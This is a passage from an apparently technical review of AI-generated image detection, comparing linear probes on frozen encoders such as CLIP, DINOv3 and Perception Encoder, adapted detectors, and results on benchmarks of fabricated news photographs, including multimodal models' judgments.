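Training on images from Qwen-Image gave the worst result, although it dates from 2025 and is the newest generator that any of the four teams used for training. This training did raise UnivFD's accuracy on Jiang and colleagues' own seven recent generators from 49.8% to 79.0%. The Reddit training set was the smallest, but its images had been through the same kind of selection and processing as the test images. After training on it, UnivFD did almost as well on X (78.1%) and Facebook (78.4%) as on Reddit (80.8%). Its AP was 92.5%, so a better threshold would probably have raised its accuracy.

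Yao and colleagues also retrained UnivFD on 2,000 FLUX-dev images and 2,000 real images from AIGI-Now. On the other eight generators, it averaged 87.8% on the pixel subsets and 96.9% on the semantic ones, compared with the 52.2% and 53.7% that Zhou and colleagues measured over all nine. CLIP's features therefore contain enough information to separate real from generated images in AIGI-Now. But the training images came from the same benchmark as the test images, and the semantic subsets show implausible scenes by design. A probe could learn to recognise such scenes, which would not help it detect a believable generated picture of an ordinary event.

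## The same method with newer encoders

Retraining UnivFD on different images does not change its encoder, which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) replaced that encoder with newer ones, released as late as August 2025. They still kept the encoder frozen and added a single linear layer. In February 2026, Zhou and colleagues published an enlarged version of the study, the one that measured UnivFD at 61.7% on the four online sets.

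### Replacing CLIP

Most of the encoders in the comparison learned from captioned images, as CLIP did. They include Meta's MetaCLIP, MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, and Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2. DINOv2 and DINOv3, also from Meta, learned from images alone. In DINO training, two copies of a network receive different crops of the same picture, some blurred or recoloured, and one copy learns to match the other's output. The trained encoder therefore gives similar vectors to different views of one picture.

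For each encoder, the researchers trained the linear layer for two epochs on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset. They resized every image to the encoder's usual input size and added no blur or compression. The table gives the mean balanced accuracy on each benchmark. The study didn't report figures for DINOv2 on the last two.

| Encoder | Released | GenImage | Four online sets | AIGIHolmes | AIGI-Now |
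|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 2023 | 85.1% | 61.0% | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| MetaCLIP | 2023 | 76.6% | 65.4% | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| DINOv2 | 2023 | 85.2% | 63.6% | – | – |
| SigLIP 2 | February 2025 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 97.3% | 84.3% |
| Perception Encoder | April 2025 | 93.8% | 89.9% | 97.8% | 89.1% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | July 2025 | 89.2% | 84.2% | 94.2% | 90.7% |
| DINOv3 | August 2025 | 96.4% | 94.0% | 97.2% | 86.4% |

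The gain is largest on the online images, where DINOv3 is 30 points more accurate than DINOv2 and 9 points more accurate than DDA, the best specialised detector there. The 2025 version of the study also tested the original CLIP using the same steps, and it reached 55.6% on Chameleon and 72.8% on WildRF. Differences in image preparation between UnivFD and the newer probes therefore can't explain the gain.

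Size explains at most part of the newer encoders' better results. The study's DINOv3 model has about seven billion weights, many times more than CLIP's ViT-L/14. But the Perception Encoder version has the same ViT-L/14 design as UnivFD's encoder, with a somewhat larger input of 336 pixels, and it still averaged 89.9% on the online sets.

Even these detectors would raise many false alarms in a collection with few generated images. If 100 of 10,000 images like Chameleon's were generated, DINOv3's probe would flag about 90 of them and 660 photographs, so about 12% of its flags would be correct, compared with 24% for Perception Encoder. On WildRF, however, Perception Encoder flagged 32% of the photographs, about the same share as UnivFD.

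### Generated images in the pre-training data

Zhou and colleagues think the newer encoders do better because their pre-training data contained generated images. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and counted addresses from Civitai and Liblib, two sites where people share generated art. The number rose rapidly from 2023. Training images collected from the recent web will therefore include many generated ones, some with captions such as "AI generated" or "Midjourney". An encoder trained on captions could learn to link the appearance of these images to those words. DINOv3 uses no captions, but it could still learn to give generated images similar vectors.

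The direct test would be to remove the generated images from the training data and retrain the encoder. Zhou and colleagues consider this too expensive and don't claim to have established the cause. They rely on indirect evidence from word matching and from a version of DINOv3 trained on different data.

#### Matching images to words

For the encoders trained on captions, the researchers compiled short descriptions. Some were about authenticity ("fake", "AI generated"), some were about subject matter ("portrait", "sunset"), and some were the names of generators and datasets. For each test set, they found the description whose text vector was most similar to the vectors of the generated images. The Midjourney images came from a Reddit forum in 2025.

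| Encoder | Best match, Chameleon | Best match, CommunityAI | Best match, Midjourney images | Probe's accuracy, four online sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | modern design | portrait | urban | 61.7% |
| SigLIP | unaltered | AIGIBench | fake | 61.0% |
| MetaCLIP | AI generated | AI generated | midjourney_images | 65.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | genuine | urban | urban | 82.2% |
| Perception Encoder | AI generated | AI generated | midjourney_images | 89.9% |
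| MetaCLIP 2 | AI generated | AI generated | midjourney_images | 84.2% |

Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP 2 fit the explanation well, but other encoders don't. MetaCLIP already matched generated images with "AI generated" in 2023, yet its probe did poorly online. SigLIP 2 matched them with "genuine" and "urban", and its probe reached 82.2%. So matching generated images with the right words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good probe.

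SigLIP 2 is a problem for the wider explanation too. Zhou and colleagues point out that its training collection, WebLI, dates from 2022, before generated images became common online. Google also trained the original SigLIP on WebLI, so the 21-point gain over the original probably comes from something else, such as SigLIP 2's additional training tasks.

A match can also arise without exposure. CLIP's second-best match for the Midjourney images was "midjourney_images", although Midjourney did not exist when OpenAI trained CLIP. The matching test used only generated images, so photographs might match "AI generated" just as well.

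Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, classified real and AI-generated images without training a detector. They turned the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo" into text vectors and compared each image with the two. On nine sets of online images, balanced accuracy was 86.5% for Perception Encoder and 91.6% for MoEViE, an encoder from 2026. Labelling every image "AI generated" would have scored 50%.

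This rule is itself a linear probe whose weights come from the two phrases:

w = t_AI − t_real

Here t_AI and t_real are the text vectors. Cai and colleagues used these vectors as the starting point for an ordinary probe and then trained it on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. The table gives the accuracy on the nine online sets for different starting points.

| Starting weights | Perception Encoder | MoEViE |
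|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.8% | 81.4% |
| "AI generated" and "a real photo" | 92.9% | 98.5% |
| The same phrases, swapped | 38.7% | 37.5% |
| "sunset" and "landscape" | 79.1% | 84.3% |

The choice of words matters much more here than in C2P-CLIP, where unrelated names worked almost as well. For OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on web data from 2022, starting from the phrases lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points. This is the best evidence that exposure helps, since an encoder is unlikely to connect the phrase "AI generated" with the right images unless its training data paired them. However, this evidence applies only to encoders trained on captions, and DINOv3, the most accurate encoder on the online sets, was trained without them.

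#### DINOv3 trained on satellite images

Meta also trained a version of the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 on 493 million satellite images, none of them generated. Zhou and colleagues compared this version with the standard one, which was trained on 1.7 billion web images.

| Training images | GenImage, mean | Chameleon photographs called real | Chameleon generated images called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
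| Web | 96.5% | 93.3% | 89.5% |
| Satellite | 70.6% | 94.8% | 12.1% |

The satellite version makes nearly the same errors on Chameleon as the 2020 detector, which caught 12.8% of the generated images. Its mean on GenImage is close to the 68.75% that a detector would get by recognising only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its two near relatives. The probe seems to have learned to recognise little beyond a trace of its training generator.

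Zhou and colleagues describe this result as proof that DINOv3's ability depends on exposure to generated images, though they are more cautious about causes elsewhere. Satellite images also lack faces, rooms, animals and almost everything else people photograph, so an encoder trained only on them probably represents ordinary pictures badly, whether real or generated. The experiment does show that DINOv3's architecture and training procedure aren't enough on their own to produce the ability.

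DINOv2 is a fairer comparison in this respect because Meta trained it on ordinary pictures from before the rise in generated images. It caught 58.0% of Chameleon's generated images and wrongly flagged 37.2% of the photographs. But it is smaller than DINOv3 and learned from fewer images, so its lower score doesn't isolate the effect of exposure to generated images either.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3*, looked for the cause in the kind of visual information that DINOv3 uses. They classified images from ten commercial generators by comparing each with the average vectors of a few real and generated examples. DINOv3 reached 73.4% and CLIP 55.9%. They then altered the images:

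- Keeping only the coarse structure gave an accuracy up to 16.2 points higher than keeping only the fine detail.
- Replacing half of the image patches with their average colour lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.
- Shuffling patches within small neighbourhoods lowered it by 5.6 points.
- Removing the fine detail and then shuffling all the patches reduced the detector to near chance.

Huang and colleagues infer that DINOv3 relies on large-scale structure, such as layout and lighting, and suggest that this comes from training the encoder to ignore small changes. DINOv2 and the satellite version had the same type of training, yet neither did well on online images, so the training objective can't be the whole explanation. DINOv3 may have learned which large-scale patterns are typical of generated pictures by seeing such pictures during training, which would be compatible with their findings.

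#### Images newer than the training data

The 2025 encoders' pre-training data may also include some images from the online test sets, Chameleon and WildRF, because both sets date from 2024 and the encoders learned from web images.

To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues built the WebAIG-25 dataset in 2025. Its generated images are Midjourney pictures that people posted on Reddit after the cutoff date of the encoders' training data. Its real images are private photographs of campus scenes.

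| Encoder | Photographs called real | Generated images called fake | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 46.7% | 71.1% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | 69.5% | 55.8% | 62.7% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 27.4% | 75.4% | 51.4% |
| Perception Encoder | 44.4% | 91.7% | 68.1% |
| DINOv3 | 97.5% | 91.4% | 94.5% |

The researchers took the low scores of most newer encoders as a sign that they depend on having seen generated images in training. But Perception Encoder still caught 91.7% of the new Midjourney images, which it should have missed if it had merely memorised generated images from the web. Its accuracy fell because it called more than half of the private campus photographs fake. Those photographs may be unusual, since they probably come from few places and cameras.

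DINOv3 did about as well on WebAIG-25 as on Chameleon, so its high scores don't depend on having trained on the test images. It may still have learned from older Midjourney pictures. Some other generators came out after the encoder being tested, so it can't have trained on any of their images. Google released Nano Banana in August 2025, four months after Perception Encoder came out, yet Perception Encoder's probe reached 97.1% and 93.6% on the generator's two AIGI-Now subsets.

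#### Results that exposure does not explain

OpenAI released CLIP before any of the diffusion models in the 2023 test existed, so CLIP's training data contained none of their images. UnivFD's linear probe nevertheless ranked most of those images as more likely to be fake than photographs. Including such images in an encoder's training data may still improve detection.

The older encoders also did about as well as the newer ones on AIGI-Now. MetaCLIP averaged 89.2% and MetaCLIP 2 averaged 90.7%, while SigLIP was slightly ahead of SigLIP 2. All the generators in that benchmark are newer than MetaCLIP and SigLIP, so their images can't have been in either encoder's training data.

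MetaCLIP 2 is far ahead of MetaCLIP on Chameleon entirely because its probe classifies real photographs better. Both probes caught about 91% of the generated images, but the share of photographs classified correctly rose from 37.3% with MetaCLIP to 94.8% with MetaCLIP 2. Generated images in the training data might explain this by making the contrast with photographs clearer, but a larger and more varied collection of photographs might also explain it.

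Another signal, how far an encoder's vectors move when an image is altered, would work only if the encoder had not learned from generated images. Labaz and Rumezhak, in *Probing Perturbation Invariance in DINOv2*, added random noise to photographs and to images from five generators, and measured how far DINOv2's patch vectors moved. The vectors of generated images moved more. The effect size, the gap between two groups relative to the spread within them, was 0.93 for strong noise. It was at most 0.13 for slight blur, which was part of DINOv2's training, and at least 1.47 for stronger blur.

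Labaz and Rumezhak argue that DINOv2 is less stable on generated images because they lie outside its training data. If they are right, adding generated images to the training data should weaken this signal. Their result shows that an encoder can respond differently to generated images because they are unfamiliar. It doesn't show how UnivFD's linear probe works, since UnivFD doesn't measure stability under noise.

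### Frozen and adapted encoders

If a newer encoder already separates real from generated images fairly well, adjusting it for the task might improve it further. Zhou and colleagues tried this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adjust a large network by training few numbers. For a weight matrix W, the program learns two thin matrices, A and B, and replaces W with

W′ = W + BA

The rank r is the number of rows in A and the number of columns in B. If W is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and r is 8, A and B together contain 16,384 numbers, compared with about a million in W. The researchers trained these matrices on the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 images as the linear layer and tested the result on Chameleon.

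| Encoder | Frozen | LoRA, r = 4 | LoRA, r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 95.9% | 71.9% | 63.5% |
| DINOv3 | 91.4% | 80.3% | 71.8% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 93.0% | 81.7% | 88.0% |

Every adapted version was less accurate than the frozen encoder. Accuracy also fell on GenImage, from 93.8% to 76.1% for Perception Encoder with r = 8. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the encoder overfits to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and loses the general knowledge from its pre-training. MetaCLIP 2 lost less accuracy at the higher rank, so the loss doesn't always grow with the number of trainable weights. These accuracies use the default threshold, so part of the loss could come from scores that moved to the wrong side of it.

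Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* that the result depends on when training stops. They trained a smaller DINOv3 on XPlainVerse, a collection that includes many AI-edited pictures, and measured AUROC on held-out XPlainVerse images, on Chameleon and on five GenImage generators.

| Version of DINOv3 | XPlainVerse | Chameleon | GenImage |
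|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 99.4% | 79.9% | 98.8% |
| LoRA, one full epoch | 99.9% | 83.6% | 97.6% |
| LoRA, stopped at the best point on XPlainVerse | 99.9% | 82.6% | 95.0% |
| LoRA, stopped at the best point on Chameleon | 99.9% | 97.2% | 99.7% |

The XPlainVerse scores are almost identical, so they don't show which version will work on other images. The 97.2% on Chameleon is too favourable because the researchers used Chameleon to choose the stopping point. The GenImage comparison is fairer, and the best adapted version beats the frozen encoder by only 0.9 points on it. Brief adaptation can therefore help a little if researchers have a varied set of images from outside the training data for deciding when to stop.

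Cai and colleagues list another adapted detector, ARA, at 97.2% on their nine online sets, compared with 94.3% for a linear probe on a frozen DINOv3 encoder. Judging by its full name, anchor-regularised adaptation, ARA limits how far training can change the encoder. Zhou and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against ordinary LoRA training on a single generator, but not against every form of adaptation.

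They also tried newer encoders in existing specialised detectors. AIDE with Perception Encoder reached 91.4% on Chameleon, below the plain linear probe's 95.9%. DDA fell from 82.4% with its original DINOv2 encoder to 75.1% with DINOv3 and 55.9% with Perception Encoder. DDA relies on traces left by a diffusion model's autoencoder (its encoder and decoder), and the newer encoders' features may contain little information about those traces.

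#### A different classifier on a frozen encoder

*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* introduced the detector PE-SMP in November 2026. Its scores are among the highest on these benchmarks, averaging 97.19% across GenImage, the four online sets, AIGIHolmes and AIGI-Now. The classifier is new, but the encoder is the largest Perception Encoder, kept frozen, so PE-SMP's success doesn't contradict the LoRA result.

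The design follows from a measurement on GenImage's training images. For each of the 1,000 object classes, the researchers compared the average direction of the real images' vectors with that of the generated ones. The shift from real to generated was partly the same in every class and partly specific to groups of similar classes, such as different birds. A single linear layer can use only the part shared by all classes.

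PE-SMP therefore divides the feature space into 16 regions and learns a pair of reference points for each, one for real images and one for generated images. The score of image x is

s(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · [d(z, rᵢ) − d(z, fᵢ)]

Here z is a slightly adjusted version of the image's feature vector, rᵢ and fᵢ are the real and generated reference points of region i, and d is the angle between two vectors. The weight gᵢ is larger for regions that resemble the image. A positive score means the image is closer to the generated reference points.

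An ordinary linear layer on the same features averaged 88.08%. Its AP was 98.98%, and PE-SMP raised this only to 99.71%. They differ mainly on real images, of which the linear layer misclassified 22.65% as fake and PE-SMP only 3.58%. The new classifier therefore mostly improves where the boundary falls, as calibration does, but it needs no sample images from the test source.

Accuracy on Chameleon ranged from 73.87% to 96.07% as the researchers varied the number of regions and the limit on the adjustment, while AP stayed between 98.99% and 99.51%. They adopted the settings that gave the highest accuracy on Chameleon. If they chose them for that reason, the result on that set is somewhat optimistic.

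The choice of layer also matters. PE-SMP averages the patch vectors from the encoder's 50th layer. Using the encoder's final output instead lowered its mean accuracy to 81.20%. Park and colleagues had also got better results from CLIP's middle layers than from its last one.

The same study tested linear layers on smaller versions of DINOv3 and got averages of 63.87% and 70.01%, well below the seven-billion-weight model's results in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. The smaller models' AP was between 93% and 95%, so the threshold again caused much of the problem. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses no trained classifier and instead measures how features react to small changes in the image. With this method, CLIP did much better than both DINOv2 and a small DINOv3. DINOv3's lead so far depends on the size of the model and on how the detector uses its features.

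Another option is to improve the training data and keep the encoder and linear layer unchanged. The detector in *SSAFE* (2026) is a linear probe trained on images selected by their Perception Encoder vectors. It outperformed the specialised detectors in the paper's comparison.

### What the newer encoders miss

Zhou and colleagues tested their probes on RRDataset, which contains original files, copies photographed from a screen or print, and copies sent through social media apps. Each cell gives the share of real images classified as real, followed by the share of generated images classified as fake.

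| Detector | Original files | Photographed from a screen or print | Sent through social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 95.1% / 93.0% | 96.4% / 64.7% | 98.0% / 71.2% |
| Perception Encoder | 92.5% / 94.9% | 91.3% / 54.8% | 98.9% / 68.5% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 78.4% / 93.9% | 79.1% / 71.9% | 93.0% / 71.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 87.1% / 93.1% | 88.5% / 55.9% | 49.0% / 70.4% |
| DDA | 94.2% / 89.5% | 96.1% / 29.8% | 93.3% / 53.2% |
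| NPR | 95.7% / 74.9% | 95.5% / 8.3% | 99.8% / 0.2% |

The newer encoders miss between 28% and 45% of generated images that have been photographed from a screen, which is easy to do. Sending the images through an app has a similar effect. The older detectors do far worse, and NPR misses almost all the images. Zhou and colleagues rank MetaCLIP 2 first because it catches the most recaptured generated images, but it also wrongly flags 21% of recaptured real photographs. DINOv3 has a higher balanced accuracy on recaptured images, 80.6% against 75.5%.

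Perception Encoder's accuracy drops the most when someone photographs the image on a screen, and it also falls to 77.8% under strong blur. Zhou and colleagues infer that the encoder depends more on fine detail than DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2 do.

#### Copies made by an autoencoder

The newer encoders fail almost completely on photographs that have only passed through a diffusion model's autoencoder. DINOv3's probe flagged 3.0% of the copies from SDXL, 7.9% of those from Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.4% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Perception Encoder did best on the Stable Diffusion 2 copies, flagging 17.0%, while DDA caught 99.7% of them. UnivFD also missed nearly all such copies, so replacing the encoder did not fix the problem.

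Whether these count as errors depends on why someone is checking the picture. A newspaper might want a detector to accept the copies, because they show a scene that a camera recorded. An investigator checking whether a file has been through a generator's software would get the wrong answer. The failure implies that the probes' success with fully generated images doesn't rest on traces from the decoder.

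#### Local edits

A generator can also replace only part of a photograph. On BR-Gen, a set of such edits made with three tools, DINOv3's probe caught between 45.0% and 61.3% of the images and Perception Encoder's between 52.8% and 58.1%. According to Zhou and colleagues, the probes miss these edits because the encoder combines information from all the patches into one vector, so a small edited area has little influence on it.

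Effort did better, detecting between 76.7% and 80.1% of the edited images. But it also labelled most of the real photographs in Chameleon, WildRF and CommunityAI as fake. The BR-Gen figures don't include unedited photographs, so some of Effort's apparent success may come from a tendency to label any image fake.

The encoder's patch vectors do contain information about small edits. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) trained DINOv3 to mark the altered parts of an image and got better results than detectors designed for that task. LoRA worked slightly better than retraining all the weights when the training set was large and varied, and much better when it was small. Marking edits is a different task from labelling a whole image, and it requires training images with the edited area marked.

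Some newer editing tools regenerate the entire picture to make a local change, which makes the boundary harder to find. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained on XPlainVerse, which contains such edits. A classifier using features from the frozen DINOv3 encoder reached an AUROC of 99.4% on held-out XPlainVerse images, so it can recognise these edits when trained on them.

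## Fabricated news photographs in 2026

Many of the generated images in Chameleon and WildRF came from people who openly shared them as AI art. People who fabricate news pictures usually hide how they made them, and may change only a small part of a real photograph. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tests detectors on fabricated news pictures, using 600 generated or edited images and 638 real photographs.

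### Finding and checking the cases

GPT, Gemini and Qwen models regularly search news sites, fact-checking sites and related social media posts for candidate images. GPT then screens the images and drafts a label for each, with supporting evidence. Human reviewers check that the evidence concerns that image and establishes that someone used AI to make or alter it. The evidence can be the creator's admission, a visible generator mark, the original of an edited photograph, or a fact-checker's published finding of an invisible watermark.

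A genuine photograph with the wrong date can support a false story, but it doesn't count as a fabricated image because it contains nothing generated. The reviewers also removed obvious artwork and unusable files but kept screenshots and compressed copies. They did not use an image detector to select the images.

The human check matters because automatic labels contain errors. For *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) built a similar collection, WildFC, from fact-checking articles. A language model extracted descriptions of the fake images from each article, and a second model matched them to the pictures on the page. In a sample of 300 images, 91.95% of the labels were right. Such errors do limited harm in training data, but a perfect detector tested on these images would appear to miss about 8% of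 them.

The fabricated images in WildAIGC-Bench include false news, images from advertisements that disclosed their use of AI, and real pictures that someone "enhanced". In one case, an AI tool sharpened low-resolution footage and added facial details that the recording doesn't show. Of the 24 models and detectors in the study, 23 classified the result as real. UnivFD was not designed for such partly altered pictures.

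### Two detectors descended from UnivFD

Yu and colleagues tested ten visual detectors, six multimodal models specialised in detecting fakes, and eight general-purpose multimodal models, but not UnivFD. The name "UnivFD" appears in their results only as a label for the UniversalFakeDetect benchmark. The most similar detectors they tested are PE-336 and PE-518, which they built by putting a small classifier on a general-purpose image encoder. That encoder has the same ViT-L/14 design as UnivFD's, but most other choices differ.

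| | UnivFD | PE-336 and PE-518 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | CLIP (2021) | Perception Encoder (2025) |
| Encoder's weights | frozen | fine-tuned |
| Classifier | one linear layer | two-layer head |
| Training data | ProGAN images and LSUN photographs | WildFake, So-Fake-Set and WildRF |
| Input | 224-pixel square from the centre | whole image, resized to a square of 336 or 518 pixels |

The two detectors also use a different loss, called focal loss. If p is the probability that the detector gives to the correct class, an image adds

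−(1 − p)^γ · log p

to the total. With γ = 0, this is the ordinary cross-entropy that UnivFD uses. With γ = 2, a common setting, an image with p = 0.9 adds 0.001 instead of 0.11, while one with p = 0.1 still adds 1.87 instead of 2.30. Training therefore concentrates on the images that the detector gets wrong.

Fine-tuning is common among recent detectors. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which the MICV team fine-tuned six DINOv3 encoders with focal loss, and Ant International fine-tuned two seven-billion-weight versions on about a million images. But fine-tuning gives up the protection against overfitting that a frozen encoder provides. On Chameleon, the fine-tuned PE-336 reached 87.68%, while Zhou and colleagues got 95.9% with a frozen Perception Encoder and one linear layer. The training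 data also differed, so fine-tuning may not be the cause of the lower score. Yu and colleagues did not test a frozen version on the fabricated news images.

### Most fabricated images passed as real

PE-518 has a balanced accuracy of 60.55% on WildAIGC-Bench, where it caught 137 of the 600 fabricated images and wrongly flagged 11 of the 638 photographs. Its mean balanced accuracy on eight other benchmarks, including Chameleon, WildRF and UniversalFakeDetect, is 95.00%. That mean is slightly inflated because PE-518 trained on images from WildRF, but it is still 94.4% without WildRF.

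The table compares the ten visual detectors. DRCT learns from images that a diffusion model has reconstructed, OmniAID combines several specialised classifiers on one encoder, and PGC gives extra weight to the strongest local evidence. "Elsewhere" is the average over the eight other benchmarks.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy elsewhere | Balanced accuracy here | Recall here | False-positive rate here | AUROC elsewhere | AUROC here |
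|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% | 98.6% | 56.6% |
| PE-336 | 92.3% | 55.9% | 20.5% | 8.6% | 97.5% | 52.1% |
| OmniAID | 91.0% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% | 96.8% | 72.1% |
| B-Free | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% | 92.3% | 74.7% |
| DDA | 85.1% | 64.6% | 37.7% | 8.5% | 92.1% | 69.3% |
| PGC | 76.2% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 14.6% | 83.8% | 46.3% |
| CO-SPY | 71.1% | 53.5% | 33.5% | 26.5% | 78.9% | 53.8% |
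| AIDE | 69.8% | 54.5% | 21.3% | 12.4% | 77.9% | 59.9% |
| DRCT | 69.0% | 57.8% | 29.7% | 14.1% | 75.4% | 66.0% |
| Effort | 58.9% | 53.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 64.7% | 57.4% |

Balanced accuracy fell for all ten detectors, mainly because they missed more fabricated images. Their recall was 21 to 70 points lower than on the other benchmarks, while accuracy on real photographs improved for five of them. PE-518's errors resemble those of the 2020 detector on diffusion images, although PE-518 was trained on far more varied data.

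#### Why a new threshold would not be enough

The detectors also lost between 7 and 45 points of AUROC, which moving the threshold cannot restore. AUROC also limits the accuracy that any threshold can achieve. Suppose a threshold gives recall r and false-positive rate f. Every fabricated image above the threshold scores higher than every photograph below it, and these pairs make up a share r(1 − f) of all pairs. The AUROC is therefore at least r(1 − f), which is never less than r − f, so

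balanced accuracy = ½ (1 + r − f) ≤ ½ (1 + AUROC)

PE-518 can reach an accuracy of at most 78%, and the best threshold may give much less. To regain its usual 95%, it would need an AUROC of at least 90%.

PE-518's published figures also indicate that lowering its threshold would tend to add false alarms at least as fast as correct detections. About 22 of its 57 AUROC points come from fabricated images it detected. Nearly all the rest come from pairs of one real and one fabricated image in which it classified both as real. In those pairs, the fabricated image scored higher only about 45% of the time, slightly below chance. For B-Free, the corresponding figure is 62% to 64%, so a lower threshold would probably help.

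#### A larger test on images from X

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) also found low accuracy, with many more images. The study used Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to misleading posts, and tested detectors on 10,866 generated images and as many real photographs that had circulated with false captions. B-Free's accuracy was 62.4%, close to its 66.6% on WildAIGC-Bench. RINE, which uses CLIP features as UnivFD does, reached 61.0%.

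Detection also got worse over time. RINE detected 74.7% of the generated images from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025, while its false-positive rate changed little. The labels were mostly automatic, but they matched a manual check for 91% of the generated images, so labelling errors can't explain most of the misses.

### Edited photographs and their originals

Twenty of the edited images in WildAIGC-Bench have a known original, which allows a stricter test in which a detector must both flag the edit and accept the original. In one pair, the edit removes two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront. The newspaper *Dazhong News* reported that someone submitted the edited version as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 models and detectors got this pair right.

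In 17 of the 20 pairs, most detectors accepted both images as real. DDA was the best visual detector and got five pairs right. PE-336 got two right and PE-518 got none.

The scores show whether a detector responds to the edit, even if its threshold is wrong. B-Free scored the edit higher than the original in 13 pairs, although it classified only four pairs correctly. DDA, DRCT and CO-SPY each ranked 14 pairs correctly, while PE-336 ranked 10 and PE-518 ranked 9, about what random scores would give. Even 14 is weak evidence, because random scores would do at least that well about once in 17 attempts, and the study tried ten detectors.

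Resizing may be part of the problem for the PE detectors. In a photograph 2,000 pixels wide, an altered area 150 pixels wide shrinks to about 39 pixels in PE-518's input and 25 in PE-336's. Summarising the whole picture in one vector may also dilute the edit, as Zhou and colleagues suggested for their frozen probes. UnivFD's crop would keep the full detail but miss any edit outside the central 224 pixels.

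*Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested UnivFD on famous photographs, artworks and film stills that the researchers had altered with GPT Image 2, for example by adding a jet airliner to a campaign print from 1900. UnivFD had an AUROC of 53.8%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 7.28% of the edits, little more than the 5% that random scores would catch. NPR, another detector, caught none. The researchers made the edits themselves, so UnivFD did this poorly even on images that had not been through social media.

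### Cropping and resolution

PE-518 is better than PE-336 mainly because it flags fewer real photographs as fake. Its larger input reduced false alarms from 8.62% to 1.72% but raised recall by only 2.3 points. The two detectors share an encoder, a classifier design and training sets, so the comparison suggests that finer detail does little to reduce the number of missed fakes.

The researchers collected 126 of the fabricated images as posts or collages with other material around the picture. They tested detectors on both the whole file and the picture cropped out of it. Cropping raised visual detectors' mean recall on these images by 5 points. AIDE gained most, going from 11.9% to 34.9%, while PE-518 went from 10.3% to 14.3%.

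Cropping removes distracting text and also enlarges the picture in the detector's input. To separate the two effects, Yu and colleagues blurred everything around the picture without changing its size. PE-518 caught 13 of the 126 images in the original files, 16 with blurred surroundings and 18 after cropping, so both effects may contribute, though the numbers are small. DDA caught 43 images with blurred surroundings and 43 after cropping, but its verdicts differed on 16 images, so framing can change the result for an individual picture even when the total stays the same.

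### Multimodal models and knowledge of events

General-purpose multimodal models accept images and text and answer in text. Yu and colleagues gave them only the image and asked whether it was a real photograph or contained AI-generated content. The table gives results for the cropped images.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors, mean of ten | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
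| Specialised multimodal models, mean of six | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General-purpose models, mean of eight | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| – Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| – Kimi-K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| – GPT-5.6-sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% |

Gemini-3.8-Flash has almost the same false-positive rate as PE-518 and catches more than twice as many fabricated images. If 1 image in 100 were fabricated, about 28% of the images Gemini-3.8-Flash flagged would be fabricated, compared with 12% for PE-518.

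The models' explanations suggest one reason for the difference. Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the same picture because the light, smoke and terrain looked right. Gemini-3.8-Flash rejected a picture of a flooded Disney World because the layout did not match the real park.

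Cropping therefore affects these models differently. Their mean recall on the 126 images fell by 12.8 points when the researchers removed the surrounding material. On 12 posts, cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and text describing the claim, and recall fell by 44.8 points. On the 35 posts where it removed neither, recall rose by 1.1 points. GPT-5.6-sol rejected a picture of a train because of a watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, then accepted the cropped version as plausible news footage.

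#### A different kind of evidence

A visual detector looks for signs of how a picture was made, whereas knowledge of an event helps a model judge whether the scene could have happened. That knowledge can expose a fabrication with no visible flaws, and it still works after heavy compression as long as the scene remains recognisable. But it can't help with an invented street scene that contradicts no known fact, or with an event that happened after the model's training. It can also lead a model to call a genuine photograph fake because its caption is false.

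The models may also have already seen these images and the verdicts on them, since the images had circulated publicly and fact-checkers had written about many of them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure may have influenced the results, and Chrysidis and colleagues give the same warning about their own test. Some of the models' success may therefore not carry over to new fabrications.

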